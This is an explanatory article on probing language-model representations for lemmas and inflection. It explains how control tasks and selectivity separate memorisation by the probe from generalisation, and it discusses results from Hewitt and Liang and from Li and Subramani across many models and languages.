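# Memorisation and generalisation in probes of word identity and inflection: what selectivity shows

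## What does a probe of word identity or inflection measure?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict either the next word in a passage or a hidden word. It turns each word into a vector, which is a long row of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of steps called layers. Nobody can tell by eye what the numbers stand for, so researchers can use a probe to investigate them. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is in the past tense. Training the probe leaves the model itself unchanged. If the probe does well on examples outside its training data, the vectors must contain information that predicts the property.

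*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of probing, traces the method to 2015 work on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. Researchers have since probed many models for many properties, but Belinkov warns that it is much less clear what one can conclude from a high score. This is especially hard to judge for word identity and inflection, because a probe can reach the right answer either by learning a general pattern or by memorising the answer for each word.

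### Four words, two groupings

A word type is a distinct form, so *walk*, *walked*, *jump* and *jumped* are four types. Each occurrence of a form in a text is a word token, so "she walked and walked" contains four tokens but three types. A lemma, which some papers call a lexeme, is the dictionary form that a set of forms share. For example, *walk* is the lemma of *walk*, *walks*, *walked* and *walking*. Inflection is the grammatical category that a form expresses, such as plural or past tense.

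The words *walk*, *walked*, *jump* and *jumped* can be paired by lemma (*walk* with *walked*, *jump* with *jumped*) or by inflection (*walk* with *jump*, *walked* with *jumped*). Li and Subramani (2025) use this example in *Model Internal Sleuthing* to introduce a study of 25 language models. They trained some probes to predict a word's lemma and others to predict its inflection.

The English data consist of 54,816 tokens of nouns, verbs and adjectives. An inflection probe has eight labels: singular and plural for nouns; base form, past and third person for verbs; and positive, comparative and superlative for adjectives. The data contain 7,848 lemmas, so a lemma probe has far more labels. Some forms, such as "walked", always have the same inflection label, but others depend on context. "Walk" is a singular noun in "a long walk" and a base verb in "they walk", so a probe needs some information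 about the sentence to label both correctly.

### From a word to a vector

A word's representation at a given layer is the vector that the model computes for it there. BERT Base, a fairly small model from 2018, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers; the much larger Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. At the input, the vector reflects little beyond the word itself. The layers then mix in information from the rest of the sentence, so *walked* ends up with a different vector in every sentence. Li and Subramani ran whole sentences through each model, recorded the target word's vector at every layer, and trained separate probes for each layer.

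Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed inventory, and a less common word may be split into two or more. By Li and Subramani's count, BERT's tokenizer splits about 7% of the words in their English sample, Llama 3.1's about 36% and GPT-2's about 42%. A split word has one vector per piece, so the researcher has to choose one. Li and Subramani use the last piece's vector because earlier work suggests that word-level meaning collects there.

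More recent evidence mostly supports them. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that a model normally reads as a single piece into two ("ta" and "ble" for table) and measured how close the vector at the last piece came to the vector of the intact word. They located where the model assembles the word by copying internal values from one run into another. In Llama 2 7B, attention, the component that moves information between positions, carries a signal from the first piece to the last in the early layers. A feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time, then combines that signal with the last piece's own vector. Across twelve models, this happened within the first 6 to 30% of the layers.

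Before the model combines a word's pieces, the last piece's vector describes only that piece. If a tokenizer split "walked" into "walk" and "ed", a probe at the very bottom of the model could use only "ed", which is a good clue to the tense but useless for identifying the lemma. The model can also fail to combine the pieces. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model's predicted continuations included "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word (draft, diet). Their experiments also leave out words that the tokenizer always splits, because these have no intact version for comparison, but those are the words for which a prober has to make the choice.

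### Training and testing the probe

Once each word token has a vector and a correct label, the researcher divides the examples into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set. The score is usually accuracy, the share of test tokens that the probe labels correctly.

A linear probe holds one list of weights for each label. It multiplies each number in the vector by the matching weight, adds up the results to get a score for the label, and picks the label with the highest score. Li and Subramani find the weights with ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

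W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Here X holds the training vectors, one per row, and Y holds the labels, with a 1 in the correct label's column and 0 elsewhere. I is the identity matrix, and λ, set to 0.01, penalises large weights. Multiplying a test vector by W gives its label scores. For the eight English inflections and BERT Base's 768-dimensional vectors, W contains 6,144 weights.

Their other probe is a small multi-layer perceptron, or MLP:

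Ŷ = softmax(ReLU(XW₁)W₂)

The nonlinear probe first computes 64 intermediate values from the vector and sets the negative ones to zero (the ReLU step). It then computes the label scores from the result, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The ReLU step lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum can pick out. In the BERT Base example, this probe has nearly 50,000 weights, about eight times as many as the linear one.

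Comparing a linear probe with a more flexible one shows whether a property can be computed as a weighted sum of the representation's values or needs a more complex function. But in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if a representation loses no information about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A high score may then reflect what the probe learned from its labelled examples more than how the language model organises words.

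### A list or a rule

A test set contains tokens that the probe did not train on, but these may be repeats of words that it did train on. Li and Subramani's 54,816 English tokens come from 11,720 forms, so each form occurs nearly five times on average, and an ordinary split of the tokens will put many of the same forms in both the training and test sets.

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) describes two ways in which a probe can succeed. It can extract an abstraction that corresponds to the label from the vector, as the researcher hopes. Or it can identify the word the vector came from and return the label that word had in training, such as "past" for *walked* and *jumped*, or "base form" for *walk*. Varying the sentence around a word makes this memorisation harder but still possible, because the word's identity remains strongly present in its contextual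 vectors.

A simplified linear probe shows how similar the two routes are. Suppose that its weights for "past" are the sum of the training vectors for walked and jumped, and that a word's score is the dot product of its vector with that sum. If the vectors of different words point in unrelated directions, the dot product of any two is close to zero. Walked and jumped still score high because the sum includes their vectors. Glimpsed, which was not in the training data, scores about zero, so this probe has only memorised its training words.

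Now suppose that the vector of every past form has two parts, one specific to the word and one, p, common to all past forms. The sum of the two training vectors now contains p twice. The vector of glimpsed also contains p, so it scores about 2|p|², and the probe can recognise a past form that was not in its training data. This probe has a rule, although it was trained in the same way as the first. Only the vectors differ, and both probes would classify walked and jumped correctly. A real probe can also combine the two methods, using the shared part for rare words and the word-specific part for familiar ones.

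Zhang and Bowman (2018) report in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* that a list of each English word's most frequent part of speech in the training data is enough to tag 89.9% of a standard test set correctly, without a neural network.

The worry that classifiers memorise words is older than the control task, the random-label test that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) called the problem "lexical memorization". They studied classifiers meant to judge whether one word implies another, as "cat" implies "animal", and found that a classifier could do well by learning that the answer is usually yes when the second word is "animal". On one of their five datasets, a classifier that knew only the identity of the second word did exactly as well as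 one that also had features drawn from the contexts in which words occur.

Zhang and Bowman probed an untrained network, with random weights, for parts of speech and found it only about three percentage points less accurate than their best trained model. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, first-layer accuracy for the random network fell from about 94% to about 75%, while the best trained model lost only about two points. They suspected that the probe, given enough examples, was memorising configurations of words along with their tags. Consistent with this, a further experiment found that a probe could identify neighbouring words more accurately from the random network's vectors than from those of any trained network.

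In *The Lazy Encoder*, Bisazza and Tump (2018) found the same problem with inflection while testing whether a translation system's vectors for French words encoded tense, number and gender. As a check, they invented a feature, assigned it to a random half of the vocabulary, and trained probes to predict it from the system's word embeddings. A linear probe reached 86% accuracy and a non-linear one 98%, even though the feature was random. They therefore kept the training and test vocabularies separate.

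### Three things called memorisation

Discussions of these results use one word for three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows from sliding between them.

Probe memorisation means that the probe's weights act as a list mapping individual word types to labels, with no pattern shared between words. This is a property of the probe, so replacing the probe with one trained on different data would leave the language model unchanged.

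The presence of word identity in the representation is a property of the vectors. Probe memorisation depends on it, since a probe cannot look up a word's label without some way to tell which word it has. But word identity can be present even when neither the model nor the probe has memorised anything. Zhang and Bowman's random network was untrained, yet its vectors still identified words, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. Identity is also easier to recover from some parts of a model than from others. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it is easier to read from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, than from the second, and that this inflates the first layer's score on parts of speech.

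Model memorisation means that the language model itself handles a form as a stored item and not through a pattern shared with other words. Some evidence for stored words comes from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), which found that in two Llama models the vector at the last piece of a multi-piece word or name loses information about the pieces in early layers. This is consistent with the model replacing the pieces with a unit of its own. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) argues that models have an "inner lexicon", with word representations drawn from the feed-forward layers. It describes this lexicon as soft, with several vectors combining to form a word, and not as a dictionary with one entry per word. Busigin and Pinter scaled the output of an early feed-forward layer up and down and found that the quality of the assembled word changed smoothly, which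 they take to rule out the look-up of a discrete entry. The form that storage takes is therefore in dispute. Evidence that a model treats *walked* as a unit would also not show whether it got the past tense from that unit or from a pattern that *walked* shares with *jumped*.

A probe and the model it is trained on can differ in whether they memorise or generalise. A model might store "walked" and "jumped" separately and still give both vectors a common past-tense part, from which a probe could learn a general rule. Or the model might build every regular past form by rule, while a probe trained on a few hundred frequent verbs memorised those verbs. More generally, Belinkov argues that a probe can show that a property is present in the vectors without showing that the model uses it. Li and Subramani acknowledge that their own probes detect correlations, not causal mechanisms.

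Hewitt and Liang proposed selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on labels drawn at random for each word type. It gives direct evidence only about memorisation by the probe. Word identity in the representation also affects selectivity, because the probe needs it to learn the random labels. The calculation does not take into account whether the model stores its words.

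## How does a control task reveal memorisation by the probe?

The control task is a second version of the probing task that uses the random labels needed to calculate selectivity. *Walked* and *jumped* share a real label, but their random labels are unrelated, so a probe can get the random labels right only by learning each word's label separately.

### Building the control task

Hewitt and Liang introduced the method for part-of-speech tagging, in which each word receives a label such as noun or verb. It works in the same way for inflection:

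1. Take the real task's set of labels. Hewitt and Liang's English data had 45 part-of-speech tags, while Li and Subramani's English inflection task has eight labels.
2. Draw one of these labels at random for each word type v, independently of all the others. Call it C(v).
3. Label every token in the corpus with the label of its type, whatever the sentence. A sentence consisting of the words x₁, x₂, …, x_T gets the labels C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T).
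4. Train a second probe, identical in design to the first, on the same vectors with the new labels. Its accuracy on held-out tokens is the control accuracy.
5. Subtract the control accuracy from the accuracy on the real task:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − control accuracy

For five verb forms, the draw might come out like this:

| Word form | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
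| walk | base form | past |
| walked | past | third person |
| jump | base form | base form |
| jumped | past | base form |
| jumps | third person | past |

*Jump* got its real label by chance, as some words will in any random assignment. *Walked* and *jumped* now have different labels, so detecting the past-tense part that their vectors share doesn't help a probe predict those labels.

Memorising a word's control label helps the probe on the test set only if the word keeps the same label there. NeuroX, a software library that implements the method, draws a label for each word at its first occurrence and reuses it for every later one, including those in the test data. The user chooses whether "Walked" and "walked" count as one type or two.

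The control label also ignores context, so *walk* has the same label as a noun and as a verb. Li and Subramani randomly assigned control labels to word forms in both of their tasks. *Walk* and *walked* therefore have unrelated control labels, even though they share a label when the probe predicts lemmas.

### Structure and randomness

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have structure, meaning that a token's label depends only on its word type, and randomness, meaning that each type's label is an independent draw.

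The language model cannot have learned the control task already, because the labels are drawn at random and have nothing to do with its training text. Its vectors therefore cannot contain a feature for "words that drew the label *past*". The probe can identify a word from its vector, but it has to learn the word's label from its own training examples.

Structure, meaning that each word always has the same label, makes the control task learnable. For example, a probe that has memorised the label "third person" for *walked* in the training set will also label new tokens of *walked* correctly in the test set.

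Shuffling the labels token by token would remove the structure. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a control of this kind, which randomly permutes the training labels and leaves the vectors and test labels unchanged. In an inflection task, *walked* might then be "past" in one training sentence and "base form" in the next. A large enough probe could still fit the training set by memorising individual tokens, but its test accuracy would stay near chance however good it was at memorising words. Shuffling can therefore confirm that a high score depends on the pairing of labels with vectors, but it cannot measure how well a probe memorises words. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave each example a random label to show that neural networks can fit pure noise, and Hewitt and Liang contrast their own tasks with that approach.

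Researchers can also shuffle labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict success or failure from a model's internal states at different positions in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so the best a probe can do is predict that position's success rate. The equivalent for inflection would be to shuffle the real labels among the tokens of each word type. *Walk* would keep its mix of noun and verb labels, but they would no longer match its use in each sentence. This could show whether a probe uses context, but it would not expose a memorised list, because *walked* has only one real label and shuffling would not change it.

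Hewitt and Liang drew their random labels in proportion to how often each label occurs among the tokens of the real task. They say the exact distribution is not crucial, and NeuroX also offers a uniform draw, but matching the distributions makes the two accuracies easier to compare. Suppose half the tokens in an inflection task are singular nouns. A probe that always predicts the most common label gets 50% on the real task, but only about 12.5% on a control task with eight equally likely labels. The 37.5-point difference would look like selectivity, although the probe has learned nothing about any word.

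The control task's label frequencies match those of the real task only on average. Each word type gets one random label, but accuracy is measured over tokens, so a few common words can skew the frequencies. If a word form that makes up 5% of the corpus is randomly assigned a rare label, that label will cover at least 5% of the control task. Repeating the random assignment several times and averaging the results reduces this effect.

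### The highest possible control accuracy

Even a probe with a perfect memory cannot get every control label right, because some test words may not occur in the training set. Let s be the share of test tokens whose type does occur there. The probe can in principle get all of these right, which contributes s to its accuracy. The remaining share is 1 − s. Nothing in the training data or the vectors gives any clue to the labels of these words, so the probe can only guess. If c is the accuracy of guessing, the ceiling is:

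highest control accuracy = s + (1 − s)c

The best guess is always the most common label, so c is roughly that label's share of the tokens. The result is an average over possible draws, and accuracy on the unseen words may be higher or lower in a particular draw.

The ceiling is 100% when every test word also occurs in training (s = 1) and c when none does (s = 0). Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used both kinds of split in a study of two Pythia models. In their seven classification tasks, which included parts of speech, the training and test sets shared word types, so a control probe could score well by memorising them. In the other five tasks, probes predicted numbers, such as how common a word or a sequence of words is, and no word or sequence appeared in both sets. These tasks were scored with R²,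 which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, and the control probes scored below zero throughout.

Researchers have less need of a control task if they test the probe on words it was not trained on. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that probes trained to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word exceed 80% accuracy on unseen words in most layers, which they could not do by memorising the training words.

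### A worked inflection example

Suppose a test set has 1,000 verb tokens, of which 50% are base forms, 30% past and 20% third person. Each word form has only one real label, and 900 of the tokens are forms that also occur in the training set. Then s is 0.9 and c is 0.5, so the highest control accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%.

Three imaginary probes might score as follows:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
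|---|---|---|---|
| List only | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Rule only | 98% | 50% | 48 points |
| Able to do both | 98% | 80% | 18 points |

The list-only probe has memorised the label of every training word. In both tasks, it labels the 900 familiar tokens correctly and answers "base form" for the other 100, which is correct about half the time. Its accuracy is therefore about the same on real and random labels.

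The rule-only probe identifies each of the three inflections from a part of the vector that all forms with that inflection share. It makes a few mistakes on the real task. In the control task, the forms of each inflection have a random mixture of labels, so with a large vocabulary the probe can do no better than always answer "base form".

The last probe is harder to interpret. Its control score is what it would get by memorising the labels of 600 tokens and guessing the other 400, so it can clearly memorise some labels. But it may not have done so in the real task. It could have labelled every verb by rule, or used a list for common verbs and a rule for the rest, and the numbers in the table would be the same. Control accuracy measures how much a probe can memorise when memorising is the only option. In the real task the probe can also use a rule, and subtracting control accuracy from real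 accuracy does not show which method it used.

### The original experiment

Hewitt and Liang tested their method on ELMo, a 2018 model now mainly of historical interest. They took vectors from its first layer for the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English sentences, and trained probes on about 40,000 of them to predict parts of speech. The probes were a linear one and multi-layer perceptrons with one or two hidden layers, each of 1,000 units by default.

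They also tried each probe with dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, and with a size limit chosen for its effect on selectivity. Selectivity is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Probe | Setting | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
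| Linear | restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Two hidden layers | dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Two hidden layers | restricted | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

With the default settings, replacing the linear probe with a one-hidden-layer probe raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on the control task. The real-task scores alone would have given no reason to think that the two probes differed.

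In *TnT*, a paper on a statistical part-of-speech tagger, 2.9% of the Penn Treebank test tokens were words absent from the training data. If the proportion was similar here, the ceiling formula gives a little over 97%. The one-hidden-layer probe's 92.8% was within about five points of that, so it had learned arbitrary tags for words that make up most of the text. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, since its 71% is far above what guessing among 45 tags would achieve.

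Hewitt and Liang ran a second experiment on syntax, in which the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word type to always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, a selectivity of −0.7. Selectivity can be negative because the control answer follows from the word's identity and a fixed rule, while the real answer depends on the rest of the sentence. Wang and colleagues also found negative selectivity at every stage of training for two syntactic properties, a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the sentence's structure.

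### Limiting what the probe can memorise

A probe that memorises too easily can be made less flexible. Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of doing this, looking for settings that lowered accuracy on the control task without lowering it much on the real task.

Shrinking the hidden layer worked well for parts of speech. A layer of 10 units reduces its input to 10 numbers, which is enough to separate broad grammatical categories but makes it hard to keep thousands of arbitrary word labels apart. In the restricted setting shown above, the one-hidden-layer probe lost 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 12.2 points on the control task. The paper gives the size of that layer as 10 in one place and 45 in another. A comparable restriction on the linear probe's weight matrix raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0.

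Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang cut the training set to about 10% and 1% of its size, expecting a probe to need fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise individual words. This is reasonable, but there may be another cause. A smaller training set contains fewer word types, which lowers s in the ceiling formula, so control accuracy would drop even if the probe remembered every word it had trained on. On the syntax task, cutting the data also significantly reduced real accuracy.

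Weight decay, which penalises large weights, improved selectivity at some strengths, especially for syntax, where it raised the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 while accuracy on the real task fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. None of the successful methods worked across a broad range of settings, and the most selective probes were still the linear probe for parts of speech and its closest equivalent for syntax.

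Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes at the time, did not reliably make them more selective. It made the linear probe somewhat more selective, but for parts of speech it made both multi-layer probes slightly less so. Stopping training early had little effect on the part-of-speech probes either. Such methods are usually meant to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang found that this is not enough to make a probe selective. The design of the control task suggests that this is because memorising a word's label helps as much in testing as in training when the word occurs in both sets with the same label. A method that discourages only what fails to carry over to the test set would therefore not remove this memorisation.

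### Mistakes with plural nouns

Hewitt and Liang also examined the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten one-hidden-layer probes. The more flexible one-hidden-layer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where "rental" is labelled as an adjective. But they often mistook singular proper nouns ending in -s for plural ones, as in the company names "Environmental Systems Co." and "Dataproducts". The linear probes made this mistake much less often.

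A memorised list would not produce this pattern of errors. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the flexible probe detects signs of plurality and of proper nouns separately, then combines them into a "plural proper noun" category. If so, a probe with low selectivity may have either memorised a list or overextended a rule. The error concerns grammatical number, so the case is directly relevant to inflection, but it rests on manual inspection and the explanation remains a hypothesis.

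*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the same work, gives a toy example of the broader problem. Linguists divide the words of an imaginary language into three parts of speech, but a model's representation distinguishes only two categories. A probe with access only to those categories would confuse two of the parts of speech, and the researcher would learn that the representation does not separate them. If the vectors also contain word identity, the probe can memorise each word's part of speech from its labelled examples. Its score then no longer shows the confusion, although the model still does not make the distinction.

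### What a high or low score means

Hewitt and Liang proposed selectivity as a guide to choosing probes and as context for interpreting their accuracy. They reasoned that the better a probe is at producing labels without using the linguistic properties of the vectors, the less its accuracy necessarily reflects those properties. A probe with low selectivity may have memorised the answers or used a pattern in the representation, and low selectivity alone does not establish which.

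Hewitt and Liang did not claim that a more selective probe is always better. On the syntax task, the multi-layer probes remained more accurate even after tuning for selectivity, and they accept that a researcher might prefer one to find information that a simpler probe cannot extract. They also intend control tasks to complement tests on untrained networks, such as Zhang and Bowman's, not replace them. When they found that ELMo's second layer gave more selective probes than its first, the blog post said that this "merely reopens the question" of which layer better represents parts of speech. There is a separate dispute about whether a probe should lose credit for memorising at all.

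The construction is still standard. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) uses it for part-of-speech probes in six languages, and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) applies it to features extracted from Llama 3 8B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts control-task baselines first in its list of standards for probing research. The construction suits tasks with one label per word. Aduah and Meyer did not use it for classifying whole news articles, or for names that span several words, because it was not obvious how to assign the random labels.

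Some of these later works draw stronger conclusions from the score than Hewitt and Liang did. Aduah and Meyer write that selectivity isolates how much the model's linguistic knowledge contributes to a probe's performance. Barez and colleagues say high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation encodes the property, and Li and Subramani treat higher values as a sign that the probe is extracting linguistic information and not just memorising.

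These readings treat real accuracy as the sum of a part from memorisation and a part from the representation, and they treat selectivity as the second part. This fails when the control score is negative, because subtracting it makes selectivity higher than the real score, and the representation's part would then be larger than the total. This happened in Wang and colleagues' study with the best probe for how common a word is, which reached an R² of 0.89 in Pythia 1B but had a negative control score.

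## What selectivity do language models show for inflection and for word identity?

Li and Subramani found that probes can predict inflection accurately at every layer of a model, and that in most layers they are far worse at learning random labels. Probes for lemmas are accurate in early layers and less accurate in later ones, and they are never much better at predicting lemmas than at learning random labels. Li and Subramani first posted the study in June 2025, and had become more cautious about what the difference means by the time they published it at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026.

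### Models and data

The 25 models have between 110 million and 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The oldest are BERT and GPT-2, and the newest, such as Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, date from 2024. Several come in versions from before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Li and Subramani tested 20 of the models on English. For each of the other five languages (Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish), they tested four Qwen2.5 models, the multilingual model mT5, and a small "Goldfish" model trained only on that language. The results may not carry over to the leading models of 2026, which are much more capable.

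The sentences come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in many languages annotated for grammar. Li and Subramani used 70% of the words for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, with the same mix of inflections in each set. The English labels are very uneven, with singular nouns making up 36% of the data, comparatives 0.7% and superlatives 0.5%.

### English results from layer to layer

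For English inflection, the linear probe is about 90 to 98% accurate, depending on the model and the layer. Its selectivity is mostly between 40 and 60 points but can be far lower near the input. In Pythia 6.9B, selectivity is 1.7 points at the input, 34.7 a quarter of the way through the model and 48.4 at the last layer.

The multi-layer probe follows the same course, and its scores show where the increase comes from. Li and Subramani report accuracy and selectivity, and subtracting one from the other gives the control accuracy. For Pythia 6.9B, the results are as follows, with selectivity in percentage points and all other scores in percent:

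| Depth | Inflection, real | Inflection, control | Selectivity | Lemma, real | Lemma, control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 94.0 | 96.5 | −2.5 | 97.6 | 98.1 | −0.5 |
| 25% | 97.3 | 67.2 | 30.1 | 89.1 | 82.7 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 97.1 | 56.7 | 40.4 | 82.3 | 72.7 | 9.6 |
| 75% | 95.9 | 51.5 | 44.4 | 68.3 | 57.3 | 11.0 |
| Last layer | 95.9 | 50.8 | 45.1 | 65.5 | 54.2 | 11.3 |

At the input, the probe predicts random labels slightly better than real inflections, probably because the input vector for *walk* is the same whether the word is a noun or a verb.

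From the input to the last layer, accuracy on real inflections varies by no more than about three points, while control accuracy, measured on random labels, falls by 46 points. Nearly all of the rise in selectivity therefore comes from the probe getting worse at learning random labels, probably because deeper vectors identify the word less clearly.

The probe's accuracy falls by 32 points on real lemmas and by even more on random labels, and lemma selectivity stays low throughout. Li and Subramani call it close to zero, which is fair for the input layer, but deeper in the English models it reaches about 18 points with a linear probe and 16 with a multi-layer one.

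Lemma accuracy falls across layers at different rates in different models. With the multi-layer probe, it drops from 92% to 32% in DeBERTa V3 Large. In GPT-2 Small, it is still 70% three-quarters of the way through, then falls to 7.5% at the last layer. In Gemma 2 2B, it partly recovers, from 73% at the halfway point to 81%, before ending at 51%. Instruction training makes little difference to Llama 3.1 8B, whose two versions differ by less than one percentage point on inflection and less than four on lemmas at the five depths reported.

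Li and Subramani also probed the output of attention on its own. In the middle layers, lemma accuracy was 20 to 40%, compared with 60 to 90% for the full vector, but inflection selectivity still reached 40 to 50 points. Attention therefore seems to bring in more information from the rest of the sentence about a word's grammatical form than about which word it is.

### Linear and multi-layer probes

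Linear probes usually had higher selectivity for inflection than multi-layer ones, as Hewitt and Liang had found for parts of speech. The French Goldfish model gives a clear example (all figures are percentages for inflection):

| Depth | Linear, real | Linear, control | Multi-layer, real | Multi-layer, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 92.4 | 52.1 | 93.2 | 80.1 |
| 25% | 95.9 | 46.2 | 97.2 | 68.3 |
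| 50% | 97.6 | 39.5 | 98.0 | 60.8 |
| 75% | 97.0 | 38.5 | 97.9 | 53.6 |
| Last layer | 96.3 | 35.0 | 97.1 | 48.5 |

The linear probe already gets nearly all the real labels right, so the multi-layer probe can improve on it by 1.3 points at most. On random labels, the multi-layer probe gains between 13 and 28 points. Its extra weights mainly help it tell apart words whose labels follow no pattern, which lowers its selectivity.

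One exception is Qwen2.5 1.5B in English, where the multi-layer probe is more selective than the linear probe at every reported depth, by 10.5 points a quarter of the way through the model. The multi-layer probe may have trained badly on this model, since at the input it gets only 67% of real inflections right, compared with 90% or more for most other models. The linear probe avoids this risk because its solution is computed exactly.

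For lemmas, the linear probe is larger than the multi-layer probe. For BERT Base and English, the linear probe has about 6 million weights, while the multi-layer probe, with its 64 intermediate values, has about 550,000. Neither probe is reliably better. Halfway through the Goldfish models, the multi-layer probe scores 92% in French to the linear probe's 71%, but 46% in Turkish to the linear probe's 97%. Turkish has the smallest corpus, which may have left the multi-layer probe with too few examples.

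This makes it harder to say whether lemma information is linear. Li and Subramani compare the linear and non-linear probes using a "linear separability gap", which they first defined as the difference in accuracy between the two. In the published version of the paper, it is the difference in selectivity.

The choice between accuracy and selectivity can reverse the result. For French lemmas, halfway through the Goldfish model, the multi-layer probe is 20 points more accurate than the linear one but 10 points less selective. The accuracy gap suggests that much of the lemma information is non-linear, while the selectivity gap favours the linear probe. For inflection at the same layer, the gap is 0.4 points by accuracy and −21 by selectivity. A reader comparing the versions of the paper could easily mistake the change in definition for a change in the findings. The earlier abstract described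 lemma information as increasingly non-linear in later layers, whereas in the published one Li and Subramani say only that lexical identity weakens with depth.

An earlier version also included random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They are non-linear too, but they predicted inflection with only 65 to 90% accuracy, and their selectivity in English was 20 to 40 points. Li and Subramani did not train them on lemmas because training on thousands of labels would have taken too much computing.

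### Results in other languages

The Goldfish models are useful for comparing languages because they share a design and trained on the same amount of text. Halfway through each model, the linear probes scored as follows, with accuracy in percent and selectivity in points:

| Language | Word tokens | Inflection labels | Inflection accuracy | Inflection selectivity | Lemma accuracy | Lemma selectivity |
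|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 44,166 | 4 | 94.4 | 34.6 | 88.7 | −0.2 |
| French | 115,847 | 6 | 97.6 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 13.2 |
| German | 84,710 | 9 | 96.1 | 59.3 | 70.7 | 8.8 |
| Russian | 193,320 | 8 | 97.5 | 66.3 | 75.8 | 15.7 |
| Turkish | 20,881 | 7 | 92.5 | 49.1 | 96.8 | 7.4 |

Selectivity is much higher for inflection than for lemmas in all five languages. The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because the languages differ in the number of labels and the amount of data. Lemma selectivity is almost zero in Chinese, where almost every lemma in the corpus has a single form. It is highest in Russian, reaching 22 points in Qwen2.5 7B. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Subramani attributed the high inflection selectivity of Russian and German to their systematic inflection.

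Qwen2.5 7B is also an exception to the pattern that lemma information is strongest at the start. For Russian, its lemma accuracy is only 31.5% at the input and rises to 96% a quarter of the way through the model, while its inflection accuracy is already 85% at the input. The likely cause is the tokenizer, which may split many Russian words into pieces, so that the probe at first gets only an ending, like the "ed" of *walked*. The Russian Goldfish model, which was trained only on Russian, starts at 90% for lemmas.

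In the same input layer, Qwen2.5 7B has an inflection selectivity of 52 points. The probe's input contains the ending but doesn't identify the word it belongs to, so the probe does poorly on random labels. If this explanation is right, selectivity that looks like evidence of a grammatical rule comes largely from how the tokenizer splits words, before the model has done much processing.

### Earlier work on multilingual BERT

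Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, had already used control tasks to study inflection in seven languages. They probed multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. They trained each linear probe on 800 sentences to predict many yes-or-no features of a word at once, such as whether it was a noun, plural or in the past tense. The number of features ranged from 35 for Korean to 89 for Finnish. The other languages were Afrikaans, Croatian, Hebrew, Spanish and Turkish.

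The control task assigned each word type a random set of features. If 4% of the training words had a feature, each type had a 4% chance of receiving it. The features were drawn independently, so a word could be both singular and plural. Real features come in regular combinations, which may make them easier to learn for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

Shapiro and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of predicted features that are correct with the share of true features that the probe finds. A probe that always predicts "no" gets an F1 of zero, whereas one that always predicts the most common label in Li and Subramani's tasks scores above zero. The selectivity figures in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

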